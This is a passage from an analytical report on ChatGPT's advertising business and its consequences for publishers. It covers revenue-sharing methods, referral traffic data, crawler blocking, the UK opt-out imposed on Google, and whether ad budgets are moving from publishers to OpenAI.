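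The answer still depends on who counts as a contributor. The calculation above leaves OpenAI out, so OpenAI keeps the first $6 and the publishers get the other $4. But the publishers' pages would earn no ChatGPT ad money without OpenAI's model, users and advertisers. If OpenAI counts as a third contributor, the three can join in six possible orders, and a publisher that joins before OpenAI adds nothing. Each publisher's average falls to about $0.83, and OpenAI's is about $8.33. Both calculations are mathematically correct, so the choice between them depends on whether OpenAI should share in the extra $4.

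### Why interchangeable publishers bargain weakly

OpenAI doesn't have to pay anyone a Shapley value. If B asks for $2, OpenAI can refuse, use A's page alone, and lose $1. So neither A nor B can expect more than $1. If they negotiated together, they could threaten to withdraw both pages, which would cost OpenAI $4. Their alliance would be fragile, though, because once A withdraws its page, B's page is worth $3 to OpenAI, and B has good reason to make a separate deal.

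Their position is even worse if their pages contain the same information. If the ads earn $9 with A, B or both, OpenAI loses nothing by dropping either one, so each publisher can undercut the other until the price is close to zero. Each would still get $1.50 under the Shapley value. A low market price is therefore weak evidence that publishers contribute little.

News from different publishers is often interchangeable. In *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues (2026) took 1,974 search queries about the war between Iran and the United States and split the articles behind the answers into single facts and comments. On average, 22.4 publishers had carried each fact or comment that an answer cited, and only 27.2% of these facts and comments came from a single publisher. The average was 35.1 publishers for news facts and 5.6 for commentary, so commentary is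 harder to replace than news reporting. The researchers chose a heavily covered story, and overlap may be smaller for other topics. The story was also about a war, and OpenAI doesn't sell ads beside answers about war.

A list of citations doesn't show most of this overlap. When the researchers looked only at the articles retrieved for each query, 86.2% of the cited facts and comments each seemed to come from only one publisher. A newspaper that appears to be the only source for a fact in an answer may have 20 possible replacements.

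Review sites seem replaceable too, though perhaps less so. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues repeated a shopping question to ChatGPT, the two sets of domains it displayed overlapped by only 26% on average. The recommended products often changed too, so different reviews may lead to different advice. That matters to the buyer, but OpenAI may earn just as much from the ad.

OpenAI can also search less. MediaPost reports that, in data from the marketing company Semrush, the share of ChatGPT sessions that used search ranged from 15% to 66.3% over the study period and fell every month from November 2025 to February 2026. The data doesn't show why, but OpenAI can clearly have ChatGPT answer many questions without citing a publisher.

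### Attempts to measure each source's share

The computation needed to calculate the Shapley value grows quickly with the number of publishers. With two publishers there are four combinations to test, but with ten there are 1,024, and OpenAI would have to generate and judge a new answer for each one.

Patel and colleagues designed MaxShapley to avoid this. A language model splits the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. The value of a group of sources on a given point is the best score among them. If source A scores 0.9 on battery life and source B scores 0.6, they split the first 0.6 equally and A alone gets the remaining 0.3, so A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.3. The method adds up each source's shares across the key points, giving more weight to the important ones. On three sets of test questions, it agreed well with human judgments of which sources were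 relevant and used less than 7% of the computation that the best earlier approximation needed.

Mobius and colleagues asked what a payment system should reward. Their simplest rule divides the value of each fact equally among all the publishers that carried it. Another gives all of that value to the publisher that reported it first. The 137 outlets they classed as premium, mostly national newspapers, news agencies and broadcasters, would receive 41.9% of the money under the equal rule and 46.3–49.6% under the first-publication rule.

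Rewarding only the first publisher would leave more than a third of the publishers whose facts or comments appeared in answers with nothing, giving them little reason to take part. The rule also depends on publication times that are often missing or vague. One specialized information site rose from 95th place to fourth, and the researchers suspect that its timestamps were the reason, since many pages record only a date, which the system reads as midnight. An equal split favours commentary over reporting, because other outlets copy a good scoop and every copy reduces what the original publisher gets.

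*Sovereign Context Protocol* (2026) proposes the much simpler approach of logging every time an AI system accesses a creator's content. Creators would divide the revenue according to the number of accesses, the type of access and the amount of text delivered. They could check the log, but a long article that added nothing to the answer would earn more than a short one that answered the question.

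All three methods apply to articles that already exist. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) models how answer engines can erode the web they rely on, and one of its remedies is a licence fee proportional to how much new content a publisher produces. This fee would account for a later loss to OpenAI that even the Shapley value leaves out. If ad money replaces publishers' income without reaching them, OpenAI will eventually have fewer new reviews to fetch.

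None of this research shows that publishers add $4, or any other amount, to OpenAI's ad revenue. MaxShapley measures how well a source supports an answer, which may have little to do with whether anyone clicks on the ad. Mobius and colleagues say that the size of the pool is what publishers actually care about, but that it is outside the scope of their paper.

### Replies to the complaint

OpenAI defends the ads as a way to pay for free access. A spokesperson told Axios that the goal was "to support broader access to more powerful ChatGPT features" (*OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). This benefits people who can't afford a subscription, some of whom are presumably publishers' readers. But how OpenAI uses the money doesn't settle whose work helped to earn it. A free newspaper still has to pay its reporters, even though it also serves people who can't pay.

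Another reply is that nobody owns facts. Once a newspaper has published a fact, others can report it too, and publishers routinely do this to each other. Mobius and colleagues cite earlier research which found that a significant share of online news is copied and that copies appear almost immediately. Whether OpenAI may copy the articles that contain the facts is a separate legal question. The four premises could all be true even if nobody owns facts, since a fact can raise ad revenue whoever owns it. But the premises show only that publishers contribute without payment. Concluding that OpenAI owes them something requires a further principle, such as that a company should pay for work it profits from even when the law lets it use that work for free. Businesses benefit from one another's unpaid work in many ways that nobody considers wrong.

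Many ChatGPT answers also don't need publishers' content. Similarweb estimates that 93% of US responses cite no sources. If that is right, it is a good reason to reject any claim that retrieval entitles publishers to a share of all ChatGPT's ad revenue. It is a weaker argument against publishers of product reviews, because ChatGPT uses their pages to answer the questions that attract ads.

Finally, ads may not cover what free users cost. At the August pace, they brought in about $1 a year for each weekly user, and OpenAI has to run its models for every question. A loss wouldn't cancel any debt to publishers, just as a restaurant that loses money still has to pay for its vegetables, but it would affect how much there is to divide. Suppose the $10 answer costs $7 to produce, with or without publishers' pages, leaving OpenAI with $3. If it paid A and B $2 each, it would lose $1, the same as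 without them. If it paid them $0.83 each, by the calculation that counts OpenAI as a contributor, it would keep about $1.33.

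## What happens to visits and to control over distribution

A publisher that gets no share of OpenAI's ad money could still gain from ChatGPT if the chatbot sent it enough readers. The anonymous executive in Digiday's January briefing expected ads to make such visits even rarer. Marcel Semmler of Bauer Media worried more about control, meaning a say in when a publisher's work appears, in what form and next to which other sources. A publisher can lose visits or control without losing the other. ChatGPT could cite a newspaper often but send it almost no readers. It could also send a magazine plenty of readers for months and then rarely cite it, without anyone at the magazine knowing why.

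### What the companies said internally

Internal emails and testimony from The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft became public on 17 September 2026. *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reported the main passages four days later. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had written that publishers faced an "existential threat" from OpenAI's products. He called the products "largely substitutive, period" and expected them to become more so as they improved. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that chatbots had replaced some visits by giving people the information on the AI platform. Another Microsoft executive described a "doom loop" that would hurt both the companies' models and the web.

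Turley's remark is credible because he runs the product and had little reason to exaggerate the harm it does. But it is an opinion about OpenAI's products in general and does not measure lost visits.

Microsoft compared click-through rates, the share of a link's appearances that lead to a click, in its search engine, Bing, and its chatbot, Copilot. For the domains of the Times and the Daily News, another plaintiff, the rates were 83–93% lower in Copilot.

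These figures concern Copilot, not ChatGPT, which has its own layout, links and users. They also measure clicks per showing, so they don't give how many visits either newspaper lost in total. People may bring different questions to a chatbot than to a search engine. But the chatbot and the search engine here belong to one company, which makes this a closer comparison than most.

According to PPC Land, OpenAI's expert in the case examined 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 instances of verbatim copying. That may matter in court, but an answer can replace an article without repeating any of its sentences. Someone who learns an election result from a reworded ChatGPT answer has as little need to open the newspaper as someone who reads a copied paragraph.

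### How many readers ChatGPT sends

Publishers' page views from ChatGPT referrals rose by more than 200% between December 2024 and December 2025, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026), which draws on data from thousands of sites worldwide that use Chartbeat's analytics software. Even so, all chatbots together supplied less than 1% of publishers' page-view referrals. Page views from Google Search fell by 34% over the same year.

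TollBit, a company that helps websites charge AI companies for access, found an even smaller share on the sites it monitors. In late 2025, AI tools supplied about 0.12% of those sites' referrals and Google about 80%, according to Digiday's *AI licensing deals, protection measures aren't slowing web scraping*. In October 2026, *Explaining AI referral traffic* (Rijo, 2026) reported newer figures from the search marketing company Ahrefs, which put ChatGPT's share of visits to websites in general at 0.21% and Google's at nearly 40%.

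A small share of referrals could simply mean that people use ChatGPT less than Google. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, separated how often people use each service from how often that use leads to a visit. Using Comscore records of the pages American households opened on desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025, they reconstructed 409,133 ChatGPT sessions and 61.7 million Google queries. They found that 5.4% of the ChatGPT sessions led to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of the Google queries. Over the ten months, nearly three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded referral from it, while the figure for Google was 9.6%.

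These figures compare ChatGPT sessions with queries. One session can contain several questions, so the gap per question may be wider than the figures suggest. But many sessions involve tasks that need no website, such as rewriting an email. The researchers couldn't see what people typed, but they could see the household's other browsing in the fifteen minutes before and after. The gap hardly changed when they compared sessions and queries surrounded by similar browsing.

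Publishers that depend on ads fare worse than average. Sites funded by advertising had a share of ChatGPT's referrals 27.5 percentage points smaller than their share of Google's. Reference works, academic sites and software tools had a larger share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's.

ChatGPT may also reduce the visits publishers get from Google. Among households that began using ChatGPT regularly, searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose for a few weeks and then fell. After 20 to 30 weeks, they were down by 13.8 a week, or about 39%. At Google's average rate, those 13.8 searches would have led to about 4.3 visits to outside sites. A household would need about 80 ChatGPT sessions a week to produce as many visits at ChatGPT's rate.

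That calculation probably overstates the loss, because people may give up the searches that were least likely to lead to a click. Shi and colleagues also warn that households choose when to take up ChatGPT, perhaps because they are starting a new job or project, so the fall in searches may have other causes. For a better test, they used a change whose timing OpenAI chose. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI gave web search to people who used ChatGPT without an account. The researchers compared 945 such households with 429 that used Gemini, Google's chatbot. After the change, the ChatGPT households used the chatbot more, but their conventional searches showed no detectable change overall. Only households that had previously searched relatively little cut back, by about 36%.

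The study covers only desktop computers and ends about six months before the first ads. ChatGPT search has grown a great deal since then, so a low click rate now affects far more searches. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its search volume had reached one-fifth of Google's.

### Fewer visitors, but better ones?

OpenAI doesn't dispute that the numbers are small. Varun Shetty, its vice president of media partnerships, told publishers in Marseille in June that he didn't see traffic as the "core value" of appearing in ChatGPT search. According to Tobitt, he said OpenAI's partners were getting fewer visits than they had hoped, but the visitors could be more valuable because some stayed longer on the site or were more likely to subscribe.

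Shetty described this evidence as anecdotal. Charles Read, co-founder of Blooloop, a trade publication about visitor attractions, said that people who came to his site from ChatGPT did stay longer than other visitors. In Chartbeat data reported by Axios, however, news and media sites received more page views from AI platforms than other kinds of site but had the lowest engagement per article. Engagement tended to be higher for health and gardening advice. This may be because people click on news links to check a fact and on gardening links to follow instructions.

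Better visitors from AI tools also can't make up for a large loss of Google traffic. TollBit found that 80% of referrals came from Google and 0.12% from AI tools. If a site with that mix lost a third of its Google visits, each AI visitor would have to bring in more than 200 times as much extra value as a lost visitor used to. OpenAI isn't responsible for everything that happens to Google's traffic. Better visitors could still be useful to a small specialist publisher that earns a lot from each subscriber.

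### Do ads make visits rarer still?

Testing the anonymous executive's prediction requires comparing clicks on source links in similar answers with and without ads, and nobody has published such a comparison. Several companies have published trends from before and after the first ads on 9 February 2026, but too much else changed at the same time to isolate the effect of ads.

Clicks were already falling before ChatGPT ads began, so the ads can't have caused the earlier decline. TollBit found that the click-through rate from AI tools to the sites it monitors fell from 0.8% in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.27% in the fourth. Sites with AI licensing deals had higher rates but a steeper fall, from 8.8% in the first quarter to 1.33% in the fourth. In the same year, Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Sending 52% Less Referral Traffic* described a large drop in referrals as citations shifted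 towards Reddit and Wikipedia. If referrals had kept falling after February, the ads would have been only one of several possible causes.

*How to Make Brand Content More Visible in AI Search* (Halliday, 2026) is the closest thing to a before-and-after study of the ads, though it counts citations rather than clicks. It used answers that the marketing firm AirOps collected for about 3,000 brands from December 2025 to March 2026. When the question was about a particular company or product, the average ChatGPT answer had 4.95 citations in mid-January and 2.96 in early March. The ads probably did not cause this decline, which began weeks before the first ad. The lowest point coincided with the release of GPT-5.3 Instant, a model that OpenAI designed to synthesize information rather than list sources. By late March the average was back to about 4.5, although the ads were still running.

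Digiday's *AI visibility is no longer about referral traffic* reports that people clicked through from ChatGPT 17% more in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first. The figure comes from DataDome, which sells bot protection and whose network includes more than 400 companies, not only publishers. ChatGPT ads also spread during that quarter, from 14% of US desktop responses in May to 26% in June, according to Similarweb's *How ChatGPT Ads Are Reshaping Paid Search*.

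A rise in visits from ChatGPT in May followed a change to its links, so it isn't evidence that ads bring publishers more visits. On 7 May, ChatGPT began turning the names of companies it recommended into links to their homepages. Similarweb's *ChatGPT Referral Traffic Near Triples Overnight* found that total referrals in its desktop panel rose by 157.7% from one week to the next. The share going to homepages rose from between 26% and 32% to about 60%. These figures imply that visits to all other pages rose too, by roughly 40–50%. Some of those pages must have been articles, but Similarweb doesn't report articles separately from product pages and other pages.

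Ads attract enough clicks to make the executive's worry reasonable. Similarweb put their click-through rate at 0.68%, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Similarweb Data* (2026). If TollBit's 0.27% for source links still held and both companies counted in the same way, a thousand answers with an ad would produce about seven clicks on the ad and three on a source. These rates don't show whether the man who clicked on the rain jacket would otherwise have opened the walking magazine.

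OpenAI could test whether ads reduce clicks on sources by running its ad system as usual for all eligible users but hiding the winning ad from a random half of them. It would then compare how often each half clicked on a source in answers for which an ad had won the auction, with separate results for news, reviews and shops. The only difference between the halves would be whether users saw the ad. If 0.27% of answers normally lead to a click on a source, detecting a 10% drop in that rate with the usual statistical safeguards would take about 600,000 answers in each half. OpenAI could collect that many quickly because ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users.

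Outsiders could attempt a weaker version with browsing records like Comscore's. They would compare free users in the United States with Plus subscribers, who saw no ads, before and after 9 February. A new link design that affected both groups equally would not distort the comparison. But subscribers use ChatGPT differently and may get different models, so the groups might have diverged even without ads. The later launches in other countries would provide a check, because any effect of the ads should appear in each country when its ads begin.

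### Who decides which sources appear

Semmler argued in Digiday's *‘A bitter pill’* that once an answer engine sells ads, the question becomes "who gets represented, surfaced, and paid?" OpenAI already decides which pages ChatGPT retrieves, which of them it cites and where the links go. Ad revenue gives it a financial interest in those decisions, even if nobody bribes it. It might, for example, come to prefer sources that leave people ready to buy something. Publishers can't see how OpenAI weighs such considerations and have nowhere to appeal.

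OpenAI's promise of answer independence addresses only part of this concern. It rules out paid mentions, but OpenAI could choose sources or design links to increase its own revenue and still say that no ad had influenced an answer.

The May change in links is the best test of Semmler's argument. Profound, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers, found that the share of ChatGPT responses containing a web address in the text jumped from about 4.5% to 20–24% in a day. Companies gained most from this. Pachal (2026), in *Brands are the biggest winners of ChatGPT's traffic surge*, pointed out that links to newsrooms are still at the bottom of answers on topics such as the war in Iran or the week's box office, where fewer people click.

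OpenAI opened its self-service ad tool on the same day, and Profound and Pachal see a connection. Clicks on company names show which recommendations people act on and in which conversations, and a system for ranking ads could learn from that. The only evidence for the connection is the shared date and a plausible motive. Profound also offers two more innocent explanations: OpenAI wanted to placate websites that complain about lost traffic, or links to recommended companies are simply useful.

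If the ad theory is right, the needs of the ad business have changed what an answer looks like and where its readers go. That is close to what Semmler predicted, and the promise of answer independence doesn't clearly forbid it. OpenAI could reply that the recommendations themselves stayed the same, and Profound did find that ChatGPT kept recommending the same brands.

Other shifts in citations are hard to blame on advertising. In October, *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reported that government health, research and regulatory sites had climbed in ChatGPT's American citation rankings while explainer sites had fallen. OpenAI doesn't sell ads beside health conversations, so it had no obvious commercial reason to favour health agencies in them. Readers may well be better off with the agency's own page, but publishers of health explainers still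 lose their place in the rankings.

In November, Crowe (2026) reported in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers had fallen by up to 90% while the publishers' Google rankings held steady. This supports the part of Semmler's argument about dependency, because OpenAI can take away most of a publisher's presence in ChatGPT for any reason, commercial or not. Also in November, OpenAI began offering publishers some data on their visibility and clicks in a service called ChatGPT Business Hub. Publishers can see from this data that their citations have collapsed, but they need more than counts to find out why.

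### Do licensing deals buy citations?

Press Ranger, which distributes press releases, and OtterlyAI, which sells monitoring of AI search, looked for signs that OpenAI favours the publishers it pays. They examined 129.3 million citations from seven AI platforms. *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports their results for June 2026. News pages from publishers with OpenAI deals had an average of 10.2 citations each on ChatGPT, compared with 6.9 for pages from publishers without one.

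However, OpenAI signed mostly large, well-known publishers that write in English, and ChatGPT might have cited their pages more often even without a deal. The study's other results fit that explanation. Across all seven platforms, OpenAI's partners had 46% more citations per page than publishers without deals. ChatGPT contributes heavily to that average, but the figure would probably be much lower if other companies' systems didn't also cite those publishers more often.

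Publishers that had signed only with OpenAI had 112% more citations per page on ChatGPT than unlicensed publishers, which suggests that the deals had an effect. But deals don't seem to increase citations in general. Google's partners had slightly fewer citations in AI Overviews than comparable publishers without deals, and Perplexity's partners did about as well on Perplexity as everyone else.

The measure is odd because it leaves out pages that ChatGPT never cited. A publisher with ten pages cited ten times each would score 10, even if ChatGPT never cited its other 50,000 pages. A publisher with a thousand pages cited seven times each would score 7, despite 7,000 citations in total. The two companies also haven't published how they chose the comparison group.

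A better study would track publishers from several months before they signed until several months after, and compare them with similar publishers that never signed. If citations rose on ChatGPT soon after each signing, but not on other platforms, the deals would be the most likely cause. Even then, the publishers might not gain many readers. Using TollBit's data, Press Gazette found that publishers with OpenAI deals had roughly seven times the click-through rate of others on ChatGPT. The same selection problem applies to that comparison, and TollBit also recorded the steep fall in clicks to licensed sites during 2025.

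### Blocking OpenAI's crawlers

Publishers that dislike these terms can try to block OpenAI's three programs from their sites. Each program does a different job, so a publisher loses something different by blocking each one.

| Program | What it does | What a publisher gives up by blocking it |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | Gathers text that OpenAI may use for training | Influence on what future models learn, but no visits from search answers |
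| OAI-SearchBot | Finds pages for ChatGPT's search answers | Citations in those answers and the visits they bring |
| ChatGPT-User | Opens pages in response to a user's question | The chance to appear in that answer, if the block works |

HasData, which sells web data, checked 10,894 domains in 2026 and found that 56.4% of news publishers blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 10.3% of the open web. Digiday reported that 50.5% of publishers blocked GPTBot, the crawler they lose the fewest visits by blocking.

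A ban on GPTBot doesn't stop retrieval, which matters more for news than training does. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) found almost five retrieval visits for every training visit on national news sites. Later figures in Digiday suggest the imbalance has grown. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, training crawls fell by about 15% while retrieval visits rose by about 33%.

The robots.txt file is also only a request. HasData tested sites that ban GPTBot in the file, and 39.5% of them served it a page anyway. The sites are partly responsible, since they can run software that refuses the connection. TollBit has more direct evidence of OpenAI's conduct. It found that 42% of the pages ChatGPT-User fetched in the last quarter of 2025 came from sites whose robots.txt files explicitly blocked it. OpenAI does warn publishers that the file may not apply to visits started by a user.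 TollBit sells an alternative to robots.txt, so it benefits when publishers distrust the file.

If a publisher manages to block retrieval, it should notice the effect quickly. TollBit's tests suggested that ChatGPT stored a copy of a page for only about 30 minutes, so it soon has to fetch the page again. Most publishers would directly lose few visits. At TollBit's rate of 0.12%, AI tools supply about one in every 800 referrals.

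The larger problem for a publisher that blocks ChatGPT is that ChatGPT can usually answer without it. Other publishers have often reported the same facts, as they did with the war between Iran and the United States. A newspaper that withdraws loses its citation, while the user still gets the news and has no more reason to visit the newspaper than before. A publisher with material nobody else has is in a stronger position, because blocking makes ChatGPT's answers worse.

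Reuters and Time block all AI bots by default except those on an approved list. This lets them treat bots that send readers differently from bots that only take text. The approach works only with bots that identify themselves. Roman Milyushkevich, chief executive of HasData, warned that publishers may be losing visibility in AI search without stopping the traffic they fear most.

### The opt-out the UK required of Google

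Publishers have had less freedom to refuse Google. Blocking its search crawler would keep their articles out of AI Overviews but would also remove them from ordinary search. In June 2026, the CMA ordered Google to separate the two. Cousins (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, describes the order as a "conduct requirement" that lets publishers keep their content out of Google's AI search summaries.

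Google announced the same day that it would offer the control worldwide, through the service website owners use to manage their presence in search. According to eMarketer's *Google’s UK-forced AI toggle gives publishers an opt-out without penalty*, opting out doesn't lower a site's ranking in standard results. A publisher can therefore refuse the AI summary and keep its ordinary link, much as it can already block OpenAI's search crawler without affecting its place in Google. The CMA can enforce Google's opt-out in the UK, whereas OpenAI's opt-out depends on the company's own policies.

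Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* lists several weaknesses in the opt-out. Google has nine months to comply. Publishers are included in the AI features unless they opt out, and Google was slow to release the data they would need to decide. Its first reports showed how often a site appeared in AI answers but not how often anyone clicked, according to Search Engine Journal. Publishers therefore couldn't tell whether a million appearances had brought no clicks, in which case they should probably opt out, or 50,000, in which case the decision is harder.

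Publishers also have more at stake with Google than with ChatGPT. Google counts more than 2.5 billion monthly users of AI Overviews and more than a billion of AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, according to MediaPost's *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out For AI*. A publisher that opts out loses any visits those features send, but a summary can still appear above its link because Google can write one from other publishers' pages.

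The CMA wanted the requirement to protect visits and also, according to its final decision, to put publishers "in a stronger position to negotiate content deals with Google". The opt-out lets them withhold content without leaving search altogether, which they previously couldn't do. Google won't worry much if a single newspaper withholds a story that twenty others have covered. The threat becomes serious only if many publishers opt out together, or if one that opts out has reporting that Google can't find elsewhere.

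## Do ChatGPT ads take advertising money from publishers?

Publishers can lose ad money to AI services in two ways. Advertisers can move spending from publishers' sites to ChatGPT, as the anonymous executive in Digiday's January briefing feared. Readers can also skip publishers' sites because an AI answer has satisfied them, which leaves publishers with fewer page views to sell ads on, even if the AI service sells no ads itself.

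### Search, awareness and experiments

Companies divide their ad spending by purpose. Search ads reach people who are already looking for something. When someone searches Google for "waterproof jacket", a shop will pay for a click on its ad because that person may be about to buy one. Display ads mostly build awareness. A bank pays to show its name to a hundred thousand newspaper readers, knowing that hardly any of them will open an account that day. Marketers picture the path from first hearing of a brand to buying from it as a funnel, with awareness at the top and the purchase at the bottom. Many companies also set aside some money to experiment with new kinds of advertising, and accept weak results from it for a while.

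Newspapers and magazines earn most of their ad income from ads that build awareness of a brand or product, so they would lose nothing directly if a shop moved its search advertising budget to ChatGPT. Review sites are more exposed because they depend on commissions.

In January, Scott Messer expected ChatGPT to attract mainly experimental money, David Caswell expected search ads to suffer most, and the anonymous executive worried about publishers' budgets in the short term.

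### Where the first money came from

By May, companies could pay for ChatGPT ads by the click, as they do for search ads. But OpenAI asked for money set aside for tests rather than money from search budgets, according to Digiday's *‘Maybe ChatGPT is a different kind of a place’*. An agency executive said a contact at OpenAI had advised "don't take from search" and suggested using whatever clients were spending on ads that reach people earlier, before they are ready to buy.

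OpenAI had a practical reason for this. Its pilot began without the pixel that reports sales, so it couldn't show advertisers what happened after a click. Advertisers who moved search money to ChatGPT would have compared the results with Google's, but awareness ads are easier to justify without sales data.

The advice was bad news for publishers, who depend on awareness budgets. David Dweck of the agency Go Fish said that his clients who were preparing to advertise on ChatGPT were taking the money from programmatic display (ads that software buys automatically across many websites), not from search. This is the most direct evidence for the anonymous executive's fear. But it comes from one agency whose clients hadn't started spending yet, and programmatic display also runs in games and weather apps, so some of the money would not have gone to publishers anyway.

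Messer was right that the money was experimental, in the sense that advertisers ask for little proof before spending it. But experimental money can come from different budgets. If a company sets aside a test fund every year, ChatGPT competes with other experiments, such as ads on a new social network. If the company creates the fund by cutting its display budget, publishers lose ad revenue.

Caswell's prediction has less support so far. In June, PYMNTS's *83% of ChatGPT Ad Triggers Don’t Exist in Traditional Search* (2026) reported Similarweb's finding that 83% of the queries that produced ChatGPT ads would never have produced a keyword ad. The man who asked what to pack for a week's walking in Scotland, for example, named no product for a shop to bid on. Ads on such questions don't replace a particular search ad, but the jacket maker still has to find the money for them somewhere. Southern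 (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Vs. Google Search Ads*, concludes that neither revenue nor survey data show how much advertising money has moved from search to ChatGPT.

OpenAI may yet prove Caswell right. According to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate puts its 2026 target within closer reach*, the company is introducing ads that advertisers pay for only if they produce a verifiable result. Advertisers can judge these ads by the same standard as search ads, and the payments would work much like the commissions that shops pay to review sites.

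### How large the loss could be

OpenAI's $1 billion run rate is 0.25% of the $400 billion ad market that Messer cited. This probably overstates ChatGPT's share, because OpenAI sells ads worldwide and Messer's figure appears to cover only the United States. Google's ad business alone brings in $265 billion a year, according to Fortune (2026), and worldwide spending on retailers' own ad networks was an estimated $174.9 billion in 2025. Together, these exceed Messer's total.

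Display advertising is a better comparison. Digiday's *Brands set to cut open web display spend 30%* (2025) cites an IAB estimate that digital display made up 12.8% of ad spending. That share of Messer's $400 billion would be about $51 billion. If all of OpenAI's $1 billion had come out of display, display would have lost about 2%.

Advertisers had already made far larger cuts to their display budgets before ChatGPT carried any ads. Tim Lathrop of the agency Mediassociates told Digiday that his clients had reduced their spending on open-web display by 20–30% during 2025. The research firm Forrester predicted a 30% cut across the market in 2026, with the money going to paid social media and connected TV (streaming on television sets). Its analyst reasoned that fewer people would visit the pages where display ads run. Jonathan Geller, co-founder of the agency Lower Cross, complained instead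 that display was "almost unmeasurable".

Publishers' losses to ChatGPT could grow with OpenAI's ad sales. AdExchanger quotes a forecast by the research firm EMARKETER that OpenAI will earn about $5.41 billion from ads in 2030. Even in the extreme case that all of this came from display advertising, it would be roughly a tenth of the $51 billion spent there. OpenAI's own goal of $100 billion is nearly twice that display spending, so much of the money would have to come from elsewhere, and search is the largest obvious source. The more OpenAI earns from ads, the more likely it is that Google loses more than publishers do, as Caswell expected.

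Even if ChatGPT takes only a small share of all marketing spending, it could take much of the money that some publishers depend on. Suppose a maker of coffee machines spends $1 million a year on marketing, including $50,000 in commissions to review sites. If ChatGPT gets $25,000, that is only 2.5% of the budget, but if all of it would otherwise have gone to the review sites, they lose half their income from this company.

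Review sites can lose commissions to ChatGPT ads without any advertiser deciding to cut them, whereas a display budget moves only when the advertiser decides to move it. If a woman who wants an espresso machine clicks on an ad in ChatGPT instead of a review site's link, the coffee machine company pays OpenAI for the click and owes the review site nothing.

### What ad sales looked like in 2026

Magnite helps publishers and streaming services sell their ad space. *Magnite net income gains 70% to $34m* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's web and app display business grew by 5% in the third quarter, measured after Magnite had paid the owners of the space. That growth is hard to reconcile with a 30% collapse in open-web display advertising. But Magnite may have won business from competitors, and the 5% figure combines publishers' websites with apps.

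Criteo, which places ads for retailers and is one of OpenAI's main advertising partners, had a worse quarter. Its revenue fell 11% as large advertisers and fashion brands cut their budgets, according to *Criteo net income drops 85% as third-quarter revenue falls 11%* (Rijo, 2026). But advertisers spent 9% more through its platform, so the fall in Criteo's revenue doesn't mean that less money reached the sites where the ads ran. Neither company's results point to ChatGPT as a cause.

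Publishers who explained their troubles in 2025 mostly talked about Google. Donna Ogier, who runs US audience work for the newspaper group Reach, told a Digiday conference that "you can't rely on Google anymore". Another executive there said a change by Google had permanently "decimated" search traffic. Penske blamed Google's AI Overviews, not ChatGPT, for its lost commissions.

Some publishers sell ads that depend much less on search. A newsletter goes straight to its readers, so an AI answer can't easily keep them from seeing the ads. Anna Palmer, chief executive of Punchbowl News, said in January that the company had already sold 70% of the ad space in its flagship newsletter. She blamed a slow start to 2025 on companies still working out how to present themselves to a new administration in Washington.

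Advertisers planned to favour other media in 2026 anyway. IAB's *2026 Outlook Study* (2026), a January survey of ad buyers, projected the fastest growth for social media and connected TV and described search as holding steady. So if a publisher's display sales fell this year, the timing of the first ChatGPT ad would not be enough to show that OpenAI took the money.

### What advertisers get for their money

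Advertisers' continued spending on ChatGPT will depend on whether the ads produce sales. The most detailed evidence comes from Maximilian Kaiser of the Vienna University of Economics and Business and Christian Schulze of the Frankfurt School. They studied nearly ten billion visits to 1,898 online shops, recorded by the shops' analytics software from June 2025 to August 2026. Their analysis of the ads covered 387 websites, 102 of which had complete revenue data.

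In the United States, a visit from a ChatGPT ad brought in $0.89 in sales, compared with $2.45 for a visit from a Google search ad (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*). The main reason seems to be that a smaller share of visitors bought anything. According to Frankfurt School of Finance & Management's *ChatGPT advertising delivers more than six times less value for money* (2026), 0.37% of visits from ChatGPT ads led to a purchase, compared with 1.17% from Google's. If these rates describe the same visits as the sales figures, the average order was about $240 from ChatGPT and $209 from Google, so order size doesn't explain the gap.

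Kaiser and Schulze then accounted for the price of a click. Google's ads returned $3.40 in sales for every dollar spent. A ChatGPT click that produces $0.89 in sales would have to cost about $0.26 ($0.89 divided by 3.40) to match that. The largest account whose prices are publicly known paid $1.72 per click, about 6.6 times as much. At that price, a dollar spent on ChatGPT ads returns $0.52 in sales.

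If the shop has 30 cents left from each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, it needs $3.33 in sales to recover each dollar it spends on advertising. Google ads bring in slightly more than that on average, while ChatGPT ads bring in less than a sixth of it.

These averages are based on few purchases. Of the 102 shops with full revenue data, 82% recorded no sales from their ChatGPT ads, so all the sales came from about 18 shops. One or two good weeks at a large shop could noticeably change the result. The return of $0.52 was also calculated as if everyone paid the $1.72 that one account did, and OpenAI has since cut its prices. Revenue per visit may leave out purchases by people who clicked an ad but bought later by another route. Advertisers other than online shops may also value visits differently. A software company, for example, may be happy to pay several dollars for one promising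 visitor.

OpenAI has published more favorable examples. According to Pulse 2.0's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1 Billion Annualized Revenue Run Rate*, one online retailer earned $3 for every $1 it spent on ChatGPT ads over 28 days, and a technology partner said that more than 80% of its traffic from the ads came from new customers, who can be worth more than their first order if they come back. But OpenAI chose these cases, and the retailer's return was still below the $3.40 average for Google in Kaiser and Schulze's data. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* notes that agencies were saying on LinkedIn that they saw no performance from the ads only days before OpenAI announced its run rate.

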